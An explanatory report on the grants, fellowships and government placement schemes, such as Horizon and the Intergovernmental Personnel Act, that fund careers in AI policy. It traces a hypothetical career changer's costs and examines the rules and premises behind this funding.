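The smallest career grants pay for a project. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 "rapid grants" worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, and estimates that an application takes 15 minutes. An earlier post, *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, describes the first 77, which went mostly to BlueDot's own course participants and facilitators and were often a few hundred dollars for computing costs. Dana asks for $3,000 to spend her evenings writing a paper on weak points in data-centre security. She cares less about the money than about having a finished paper to show people.

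People who leave a job need larger grants. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a programme that covers degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration, for people at any career stage and in any country. According to Open Philanthropy's *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*, the programme began in 2020 mainly as support for graduate study. The funder later broadened the description. The short application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, transcripts and a few questions. Coefficient Giving aims to answer within six weeks.

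The funder looks for applicants who have engaged deeply with catastrophic risk or the long-term future, and wants to know how the grant would lead to a career and how that career would reduce the risk. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, used a first grant in 2020 to spend a year moving into AI governance, half at a legal research institute and half with a research group on catastrophic risk. A second grant, in late 2021, supported his doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge. He told the funder that without it he would probably have had to pay for his studies with other work.

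BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000. It has awarded 84 so far, totaling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each on average. Recipients must work full-time on the transition and send weekly updates. BlueDot wants evidence that they have already begun the transition, such as a paper or a project. It generally won't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, which it considers an indirect route for most people. The grant is not a salary, so Americans who leave a job also lose their employer's health insurance. Recipients who find a full-time job early return the remaining money.

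In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that "for the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications to its own programme jointly with BlueDot, while keeping the final decisions. The two schemes overlap, and BlueDot's staff may know applicants from their courses, so the arrangement probably saved time. However, applicants who might have had two separate assessments got one shared assessment instead. The organisations were already close. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a copy of the funder's grant record, shows a two-year award of $2,468,511 to BlueDot.

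Horizon's Career Accelerator offers money and advice, and participants can keep their jobs. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, a notice for students at the University of Wisconsin, it runs for nine months from September 2026. Each participant gets a mentor with policy experience. Optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, and the rest of the program typically takes less than two. Staff help with CVs, writing samples and questions about security clearances, share unadvertised jobs, and introduce participants to hiring managers. Participants can also request up to $100,000 for things like an unpaid policy post, a move to Washington or a gap of three to twelve months between careers. Horizon decides each request at its discretion.

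Dana joins the Accelerator to get a mentor and doesn't ask for money yet. Her mentor, a former Senate aide, tells her that her data-centre paper is twice as long as anything anyone in Congress will read.

### Fellowships as a trial of the work

GovAI's seasonal fellowships are the best-documented trial. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for three months in London, from 18 January to 9 April, with travel support and a desk. The Washington fellowship runs on the same dates and still pays $21,000, according to Opportunities for Youth's *DC Fellowship 2025-26 by GovAI* (2026). Fellows in both cities choose their own topic. GovAI can sponsor visas for London but not for Washington, so a Brazilian economist who wants to work on American policy would have to do it from London.

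IAPS fellows have less choice of subject but more contact with work already under way. Under IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, all fellows spend two weeks in Washington and then ten weeks with a mentor, usually on one of the mentor's own projects. Fellows on the research track write a report, while those on the applied track might organise a workshop, review draft legislation or help a grantmaker assess applications. More than half of the previous cohort stayed for another 4 to 12 weeks.

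RAND, a large American research organisation that advises government, offers fellowships that are closer to a job. The listing *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* says they typically last six months, can be renewed for up to three years, and are open to people ranging from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Applicants must be able to get a security clearance. Foundations matter here too, since donors fund much of the centre's research, according to RAND's *Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

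In Europe, Talos Network lets people try AI policy in two stages. About 50 people a year take an eight-week reading course and attend a one-week summit in Brussels. Talos then places the strongest in think tanks, governments and international organisations for six months of paid work. People can therefore learn whether the subject suits them before giving up their current work or studies. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (2025), Israel Mason-Williams, one of 20 fellows chosen from thousands of applicants in early 2025, describes doing the first stage alongside a doctorate.

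| Fellowship | Length | Money | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | Three months | £12,000 | 36 in winter 2026 |
| GovAI, Washington | Three months | $21,000 | 16 in summer 2026 |
| IAPS | Three months | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Up to 45 in spring 2027 |
| RAND | Usually six months, renewable | $40,000–$200,000 | Not published |
| Talos | Eight weeks and a summit, then six months for some | About €20,000 to fund a junior placement | About 50 a year |

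The information on GovAI's intakes comes from the lists of fellows in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

For a recent graduate, $21,000 for three months is a good wage, but Dana would have earned about $35,000 at the hospitals in the same time, and nobody has promised her a job in April. She applies to GovAI's Washington fellowship anyway, gets in, and resigns in January.

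### Choosing people without credentials

AI governance has no professional licence and few degrees of its own. Its entrants include lawyers, engineers and economists, and IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a Marine Corps pilot as a senior fellow. GovAI sets no strict degree requirement and looks for clear writing, sound reasoning, useful expertise and judgement about which questions are worth studying.

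These programs also receive many applications. GovAI received 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. At ten minutes each, the 2025 applications would have taken 3,000 hours to read, more than a year and a half of one person's working time, and the talent team had four members that year. For its London research track, GovAI therefore gives applicants who pass a first screening a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Those who pass do a paid work test, which is a sample of the job's tasks, followed by an interview and reference checks. The process ends in October for a January start. IAPS uses a written task and two interviews, one of them pre-recorded, and Horizon's Accelerator may also use a short paid test.

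A work test helps someone like Dana because the selectors can judge her memo without caring where she studied. But according to the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later performance, and staff with thousands of forms to read can give each one very little time. Some good applicants will therefore fail partly by chance, which is a reason to apply to several programmes and not to read much into one rejection.

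Applying to several takes time, though. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on an application to MATS, a research programme mainly for technical AI safety: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The log records no offer. Acceptance rates below 5 per cent are so common that *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* provides a calculator for deciding whether an application is worth the hours. A student can find 22 hours more easily than a parent with a full-time job, and the pay for a work test only partly makes up for that.

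References often count for more than any test. MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, and found that the strongest signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing about them from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references carried little weight, and one complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Anyone can also refer a candidate to GovAI through an online form, though people who already follow GovAI are the most likely to find it.

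This preference largely explains why later stages recruit from earlier ones. Few programmes require a previous course or fellowship, but someone who has done one has a work sample, knows the vocabulary, has heard about the next opening and can name a referee the selectors know. A reference from a BlueDot facilitator who has read one of Dana's papers could help her more than one from her manager at the hospitals praising her ten years' service.

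The route into technical AI safety has a standard order. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a 2026 post announcing a new programme from the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation, traces it from BlueDot through three further programmes, the last of them MATS, to a junior research post. Policy careers are less regular but show the same links between programmes. Severin Field, an engineer at Intel, completed MATS before joining IAPS as a fellow. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, took a BlueDot course, then used a grant from Coefficient Giving to leave her job and take a master's degree, and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving features her among its past recipients, so her case does not show how many people complete the route.

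Recruiting this way is reasonable for each programme because it lowers the risk of picking an unsuitable candidate. Across the field, it gives a large advantage to people who heard about the first course early, and it may make recruits more alike.

### First jobs, mentors and senior posts

There is usually a gap between the end of a fellowship and the start of a job. In February, Dana asks Coefficient Giving for $8,000 a month for up to six months to cover a job search and a second paper. She could have asked Horizon or BlueDot instead. After four months, RAND hires her. Coefficient Giving requires recipients to report new income and may reduce their grants in response. It stops Dana's payments, so she receives $32,000 of the possible $48,000.

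In late 2025, RAND advertised fixed-term posts for technical policy researchers at $116,600 to $128,000 for the middle of three grades. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* lists a wider range, $88,000 to $211,900, for a broader post. Dana could also have applied for a Horizon Fellowship in a government office, which pays from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year according to a notice at Rutgers. Suppose she takes the RAND post at $125,000. Between leaving the hospitals in January and starting at RAND in August, she loses about $84,000 in salary and receives $53,000 from the fellowship and the career grant. Foundations have covered almost two thirds of the cost of her move, but not the lower salary that follows.

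GovAI also offers a longer first post, a year as a research scholar. It had 15 scholars in 2025 and planned for 18 to 20 in 2026. Some stay on, including John Halstead, who took a more permanent research post and now leads the team that studies how people might use AI to cause serious harm. Funders hope that newcomers will, like him, become able to supervise the next ones.

Supervisors are scarce, and the number of junior places may have grown faster than the number of people who can train and employ those who fill them. GovAI's figures lend this some support. It hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025 (74 in its director's introduction), 125 per cent more than the year before, while its research team grew 55 per cent, from 11 to 17. The ratio therefore rose from about three fellows per researcher to nearly five. The fellows came in three groups over the year and some had outside supervisors,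 so nobody was supervising five at once. For 2026 GovAI planned about a quarter more fellows and 25 to 50 per cent more researchers, which would stop the ratio from rising.

The imbalance looks larger across AI safety as a whole. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* expected about 20 research fellowships, technical and policy together, to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that just over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing AI risks in 2025. On these figures, one year's fellows would outnumber the whole workforce by about two to one. That ratio overstates the problem, because some people do two or three fellowships in a row, and because Kairos and Constellation themselves put the number of researchers at a few thousand. Even so, few professions have nearly as many trainees each year as practitioners. For governance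 alone, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year.

Employers' accounts fit this picture. Many of those MATS Research interviewed had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise new staff. They chose candidates who needed almost no supervision, which shut out many of the juniors the fellowships had just trained. Three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work well without a mentor nearby. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of them worked on technical safety, and the evidence on policy jobs is thinner. Policy employers mainly complained that technically strong candidates did not know how government works, which agencies exist or how to deal with people who disagree with them. Another research fellowship would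 do little to teach them this, but a year in a congressional office might.

The shortage is partly due to higher standards. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. It also became more selective about fellows, accepting 33 per cent of applicants in 2022 but only 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

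Funders and the organisations they support mostly accept that senior people are scarce, but argue for recruiting different people rather than fewer. BlueDot Impact is designing a grant for people with strong records who would leave established careers, and argues in *The Bridge* that the main bottleneck is "getting the right people to go all-in". Talos has started a programme for experienced professionals and budgets €50,000 for a year-long senior placement. It initially mentioned ten or more years' experience, but its 2026 call asked for at least eight for the placement track, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). One recent IAPS fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, had been a senior civilian official in the US Army.

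They are also training people for work other than research. Kairos and Constellation report that a research vacancy often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while a post for a programme manager or chief of staff may draw hundreds of applications but no more than five suitable candidates. They count about seven programmes for people in such roles, with around 300 places a year, and have added a three-month residency for 15 to 30 more. GovAI tried an applied track in London in summer 2026 and offered it again in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Of these staff, research managers could relieve the mentor shortage most directly, because they keep projects on course and comment on drafts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that they need not be outstanding researchers.

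Another argument for junior recruitment in the same review is that at least a few governance fellowships left places unfilled despite having plenty of applicants. If the selectors judged well, the field still lacks strong beginners, and wider outreach would help. But the selectors may have been too cautious or too rushed, in which case the programmes could fill those places from the applications they already have.

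Recruiting experienced people is the most convincing part of the reply, because it could add supervisors without waiting a decade for today's fellows to gain experience, but it remains largely untested. An Army official knows how a department spends money and how to run a staff, but she may need a year or two of teaching before she can judge a paper on AI chips. Talos says it does not yet know whether senior fellows achieve more, and sooner. Until that is known, programmes that add junior places could at least publish how many supervisors they have and how many entry-level jobs opened in the past year, so that someone in Dana's position can judge her chances before she resigns.

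## Placing fellows in government offices

A placement fellowship pays or arranges for a person to work for a limited time in a government office or think tank. A think tank can take a fellow on whatever terms it and the charity agree, but American law generally requires public money to pay for public work. Otherwise, a company or wealthy donor could staff the office that regulates it. A charity therefore needs an exception to place an AI specialist in a federal agency or a senator's office.

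The executive branch and Congress have separate exceptions, though a single programme may use both. A federal agency may borrow someone from an outside organisation for work of "mutual concern and benefit" to both, in the words of the federal Office of Personnel Management. A congressional office may take a fellow only if the programme is educational and mainly benefits the fellow.

### The executive branch

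The criminal code generally bars federal employees from taking a salary for their government work from anyone but the government. The main way around this is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies and outside employers lend each other staff. Congress meant it to strengthen state and local governments, but Cui, Ho and colleagues, legal scholars at Stanford, found in *Governing by Assignment* (2024) that within about five years federal agencies were using it to fill their own posts. In 1978, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress opened the scheme to "other organizations", which include some nonprofits. By 2022, people on these assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation. President Biden's National AI Director was also on such an assignment.

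The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) allows a nonprofit to lend a fellow to an agency only if one of the nonprofit's principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the fellow checks this itself, using the nonprofit's articles, bylaws and tax letter. The fellow must have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. The agency, the nonprofit and the fellow then sign an agreement that records their obligations. The assignment can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. After four years in a row, the fellow has to return to the nonprofit for at least 12 months before starting another assignment.

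The 90-day condition suits a university lending a professor better than it suits a fellowship, which hires people in order to lend them. Horizon starts paying its fellows a full-time salary when their placements begin. Its notice for the 2027 cohort does not name the law it uses to place them. Agencies can also use Schedule A(r), a rule that lets them appoint people from fellowship programmes without the usual open competition. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) covers both this rule and the Act.

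Under 5 USC 3374, an agency can either appoint a person it borrows from a nonprofit or take her on detail. If it appoints her, she goes on the federal pay scale and counts as an employee for nearly all purposes. On detail, she stays on the nonprofit's payroll and counts as a federal employee only under certain laws, mainly those on ethics and liability. Cui and colleagues think most people who come into the government this way are on detail. The agency may repay the nonprofit for all, part or none of her salary, and the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research team, has signed agreements of all three kinds. If the agency repays nothing, the nonprofit covers her whole salary, usually with money from donors. The Office of Government Ethics does not treat the nonprofit's payments as an illegal private salary, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act provides for sharing costs. A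 detailee can earn much more than the government would pay for the same job.

The agreement has to name an immediate supervisor. The agency and the nonprofit can negotiate who this is, but Horizon leaves the choice entirely to the host. Agencies differ on how much authority a detailee may have. The US Geological Survey lets detailees supervise federal staff, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development does not. White House guidance reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as setting agency policy and choosing who receives grants, for federal employees. Cui and colleagues argue that this limit does not apply to people on assignment, though the Defense Department's inspector general criticised an office in the 1990s for ignoring it. Agencies can usually avoid the question by requiring an official to approve the fellow's recommendations. For instance, a fellow could draft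 an export rule for AI chips as long as an official decides whether to adopt it.

Writing for the Office of Government Ethics, Cusick (2006) reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that detailees must follow the same standards of conduct as other executive branch employees. They may not represent outsiders in dealings with the government or take part in a "particular matter" in which they or their home employer has a financial interest. Cui and colleagues describe a manager from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who, while on assignment at the Defense Department, directed $40.8 million of procurement, including about $11 million for Livermore. The office sought a waiver only after the manager had started work.

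A particular matter must focus on specific people or companies, or on a distinct group of them, so the ban does not cover broad policy. The ban also concerns only financial interests. A charity would rarely gain or lose money from a rule on testing AI models, so its fellow could probably work on that rule even if the charity's donors had strong views about it.

The charity keeps one power over the fellow, which is to end the assignment. Either the charity or the agency can do this at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible, and the assignment ends automatically if the charity stops employing her.

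The public can learn very little about these arrangements. Agencies used to send the Office of Personnel Management a copy of every agreement, but since 1996 they have only had to keep their own. No public list shows who is serving under the Act or who pays them. Some detailees in senior posts must file financial disclosures. For the rest, a journalist can request agreements from each agency under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2022 Congress's auditors recommended that the personnel office collect fuller data, but the office objected that this would burden agencies and discourage them from using the Act. Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review in January 2023, after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Cui and colleagues defend the assignments because the work would sometimes go undone without them,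 but they want the government to publish the names, employers and pay of senior assignees every year.

### Congress

The Act does not cover the staff of senators and representatives. The U.S. Code's definition of a federal agency includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but not members' offices. Congressional offices rely instead on exceptions to their own ethics rules.

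In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that adds to a member's official budget. The House Ethics Committee recalled in a 1990 letter to members that the commission that proposed the ban wanted a "wall" between official and private funds. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) also applies the ban to free labour, but exempts fellowships that are mainly educational and give no undue advantage to special interests.

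The manual defines a fellow as someone on an established mid-career education programme whose usual employer keeps paying her. This fits a company scientist on a year's leave better than a Horizon fellow, whom Horizon pays only for the fellowship. But the manual also gives an example of an acceptable visiting fellow who lives on a stipend from an educational programme, so the committee does not seem to apply the definition strictly.

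The House member may select or approve the fellow, and the office assigns her work. Neither the member nor the staff may raise money for the programme that sends her. She must follow the same rules on gifts and speaking fees as House employees but may not carry a House business card.

She also may not do work that benefits her sponsor, directly or indirectly, except through what she learns. In another of the manual's examples, a drug company pays one of its scientists to spend a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. It is harder to tell what would benefit a charity that has nothing to sell but whose donors want stricter AI laws, and the manual does not address this. The manual also says that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ, and recommends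 that offices ask fellows to agree to behave creditably.

The Senate has a similar test. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational. A fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The guidance also states the ban more broadly, applying it to the interests of any outside entity that funds the programme. On a strict reading, the broader version would stop a charity devoted to AI policy from sending anyone to work on AI. Senate offices evidently don't read it that way, since several have fellows from technology charities working on AI. But if "interest" means only financial interest, the rule would hardly restrict such fellows.

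The Senate does require more disclosure. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a fellow stays longer than four weeks, her supervisor must report her pay and its source when she starts, every quarter and when she leaves. Fellows who stay more than 60 days must also file a personal financial disclosure if their pay is above a threshold, which was $150,160 a year in 2025. That is more than the $130,000 salary of an ordinary Horizon fellow and less than the $190,000 of a senior one.

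Offices have often ignored these rules. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined 2,014 Senate forms filed between 1988 and 2016. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton told a House committee during the COVID-19 pandemic that about 16 per cent of the forms did not name the source of the fellow's pay and 17 per cent left out the amount. Nearly half of one programme's 87 former fellows had served in the Senate, and 76 per cent of those had no paperwork on file. People had to visit a Senate office in person to see the forms, and the House kept no records of fellows.

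Even a complete form may not identify the original source of the money. Stretton found one fellow who had named the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as the payer, although the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation. If Horizon pays a fellow, an accurate form lists Horizon but not its donors.

Stretton also considered why an office would take an expert who could not work on her own subject, and answered that these programmes exist to educate fellows, not to supply free labour. This is a fair reading of the rules, but offices are short of staff and want fellows largely for what they already know. Stretton himself called fellows' expertise valuable and urged Congress to pay for more expertise of its own. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he has since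 accused Horizon's fellows of a conflict of interest, which Horizon denies.

### The Horizon Fellowship

Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea in 2019 while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of few programmes that could give the technical applicants a start in policy.

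Zwetsloot had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy, the think tank's main funder, agreed to run a trial fellowship with him in charge. Open Philanthropy (2022) put $2,869,940 into the first cohort of 15, or about $191,000 per fellow including running costs. Some of the money went to the fellows and some to their hosts. Only five fellows went into government: three to executive agencies, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate subcommittee. The rest joined think tanks and other nonprofits, where no special legal exception was needed.

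The Horizon Institute for Public Service then took over the programme as an independent organisation. According to an advertisement for a job there, it has made more than 80 placements since 2022 and has another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort.

Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026. According to Binghamton University's notice for students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They apply for one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

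The training runs from January to March 2027. Rutgers University lists it as ten weeks long in a similar notice. Fellows study part-time and online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people working in the field.

Fellows look for a host in April and May. Horizon introduces them to offices, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, but the fellows decide where to apply and the hosts decide whom to accept. Most fellows receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Placements usually start in the summer and last six months for junior fellows and a year for others, with the possibility of a second term. A fellow who spends the first year at a think tank can move to a government office for the second. The host directs the fellow's work, while Horizon pays the salary and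 offers career advice.

This sequence would have been safer for Dana than resigning for a three-month fellowship. If she had applied to Horizon in August 2026 and got in, she could have kept her hospital job throughout the training and resigned in the summer of 2027 with a placement already arranged.

| Level | Typical experience | Salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no doctorate | $78,000 | Think tanks |
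| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | $130,000 | Executive branch, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | Executive branch, Congress, think tanks |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Executive branch |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | From $250,000 | Executive branch |

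On top of these salaries, fellows in the regular programme get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said at the time that he did not want to set salaries so high that they attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

The senior level is new for 2027. Senior fellows will typically lead projects or advise senior officials, so Horizon is now trying to recruit mid-career professionals, as the research fellowships do. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. Horizon does not explain why in its notice, but the restriction avoids any conflict with the House's definition of a fellow as someone in mid-career.

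### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In July 2026 Horizon announced a faster programme for the executive branch. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, relays Horizon's explanation that the newest AI models had drawn attention to security risks and the government was short of staff who understood AI, cybersecurity and related fields. Horizon had an obvious interest in describing the problem this way, but according to Cui and colleagues, White House officials had already called workforce problems one of the biggest barriers to carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI in late 2023.

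The regular fellowship is for people moving into public service and requires no policy experience. The Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who can be useful from their first day, including former officials. Rapid Response fellows work full-time on AI security, mostly in Washington. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who have or have had a security clearance, because several of the likely hosts require one and getting it can delay a start date. Applications were due on 22 July, less than three weeks after Ogar's post, and Horizon wanted placements to begin as soon as possible.

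The pay is much higher than in the regular programme. Someone with four years' experience would earn $130,000 as an ordinary Horizon fellow but at least $170,000 here. A senior fellow on $250,000 earns more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale and would probably have to take a pay cut to stay in government. The higher pay goes against Zwetsloot's earlier reasoning about salaries, but it makes sense if the aim is to fill a gap quickly rather than to start careers.

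The emphasis on immediate usefulness also fits the executive branch better than Congress. An agency can borrow an expert because it needs her, whereas a senator would have to judge that a former official paid $250,000 was there mainly to learn. If Horizon uses the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 90-day condition could still cause delays, because Horizon has to employ new recruits for that long before an agency can take them, unless another eligible organisation already employs them. No placements appear to have become public by early December 2026, though agencies doing security work may have reasons not to announce them.

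### Other programmes

TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 fellows in its 2026 cohort with their offices and subjects. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans, and one for the House Appropriations Committee, where the list does not specify the party. Nine work on AI, including one who covers AI and data centres for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, and another who covers AI and energy for Julie Fedorchak, a Republican from North Dakota.

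Ten of the 15 fellows are in the House, so the public might not know they were there without lists like this. The list omits their pay and TechCongress's donors. Senate rules require offices to report the other five fellows' pay, but not the donors.

The Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellowship drew 3,700 applicants in 2026, according to the Federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Fellows develop detailed policy proposals, for example on how the government should evaluate advanced AI models before using them. This kind of work can be done outside a government office. A senator's staff may accept research and even draft bills from an outside organisation, as long as they do not direct its work. The office therefore has less control over the result than it would over the work of a fellow placed there, and if the author urges the office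 to support a bill, the lobbying limits on charities can apply.

AAAS has been placing scientists in government since the 1970s and draws on a wider range of sponsors than Horizon does. Another organisation may pay for an AAAS fellow, as in the IEEE-USA case. This makes the programme less dependent on any one donor but can make it harder to tell who pays for a particular fellow. Executive branch offices that want a fellow can register through AAAS's *Host agency hiring mechanisms*.

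The government also recruits technologists at its own expense. After President Biden's AI order, the Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us* invited federal agencies to propose AI projects by 15 December 2023, for a cohort starting the next summer. The programme's staff then interviewed the agencies and looked for suitable fellows. The government paid the fellows' salaries, so they had no outside sponsor whose interests they needed to avoid. The programme also identified agencies' needs before looking for fellows, whereas Horizon chooses its fellows before they have a host. A Horizon host can turn down any fellow, but it chooses from a group Horizon has selected.

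Zwetsloot does not think fellowships can solve the staffing problem alone. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the programmes are too small to meet the demand and that the government needs this expertise on its permanent staff. Cui and colleagues would also prefer to reform federal hiring, but think that is unlikely. They suggest that one agency, such as the General Services Administration, could collect requests for short projects once or twice a year and match outside experts to them. Universities and charities could still share the cost of salaries.

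## The case for funding AI policy careers, premise by premise

Coefficient Giving has paid for AI policy careers for about a decade, and its staff have explained why in unusual detail. Its early money went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres because the field was so small, according to Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grants, gave the fullest account of the reasoning in two essays from 2020 and 2021. In 2026 Coefficient Giving put its work on US AI policy under Caleb Watney, who had co-founded a think tank called the Institute for Progress. The argument in these and later writings comes down to six premises:

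1. Governments will make consequential decisions about AI.
2. They lack people who understand it.
3. The shortage is of people more than of ideas or money.
4. Neither the state nor the market will fill it in time.
5. Trained people will make the decisions better.
6. Their careers will mature soon enough to matter.

A donor who gives each of the six premises an independent 80 per cent chance of being true should put the chance that all six are true at 26 per cent. The premises are not really independent, and a grant with a low chance of success can still be worth making if the stakes are high enough. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser accepted that his grants might never achieve much. He called this approach "hits-based giving" and defended it by the scale of the changes he expected from AI.

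### Governments will make consequential decisions about AI

Governments already make some decisions about AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, the European Union has an AI Act, and California's SB 53 imposes safety and transparency duties on large developers. Governments are also large users of AI. In 2025, 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69 per cent more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, because the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action. For more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in use, agencies left out some of the safeguard information that the White House budget office requires.

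Someone could accept all this and still think that companies will make the most important decisions, such as when to train a more powerful model and whether to release it. Muehlhauser partly agrees. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he guessed that many of the most important decisions would fall to technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, but also to AI companies with very large computing resources and perhaps to a few chipmakers.

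This premise is the safest of the six, because the argument needs only some important decisions to rest with governments. Companies need export licences, building permits and government contracts, and a legislature can change what they are allowed to do. A donor who thinks companies matter more can pay for people to work there, and the fellowships described in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) already lead to jobs in AI companies as well as in government.

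### They lack people who understand it

The federal government lost a large part of its technical staff in 2025. Between 20 January and 31 December, 19,519 people left its jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications, according to official data reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Agencies replaced fewer than one in eight of them, for a net loss of 17,228. About 450 were laid off. Most of the others retired, resigned or took an offer to resign early on full pay, though many former staff dispute that they left by choice.

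The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected figures on all civilian staff at 22 large agencies for *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Several of these agencies matter for AI policy. For example, the Commerce Department oversees AI standards and chip exports, and the National Science Foundation funds university research.

| Agency | Staff, December 2024 | Staff, January 2026 | Change | Left | Hired |
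|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 48,804 | 41,606 | −14.7% | 10,591 | 3,698 |
| Defense | 778,188 | 695,248 | −10.7% | 116,089 | 32,330 |
| Energy | 17,607 | 12,431 | −29.4% | 5,038 | 512 |
| General Services Administration | 13,391 | 8,467 | −36.8% | 5,180 | 232 |
| National Science Foundation | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32.5% | 621 | 41 |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% | 377,722 | 127,360 |

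Hiring since then has recovered only a small part of the loss. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into government for two years. It aimed for 1,000 people in its first intake and had about 500 at work by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Those 500 equal about 3 per cent of the previous year's net loss. AI specialists were scarce even before the cuts. Brookings found that just under 3 per cent of the more than 56,000 technical vacancies the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The number of vacancies mentioning AI rose to 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

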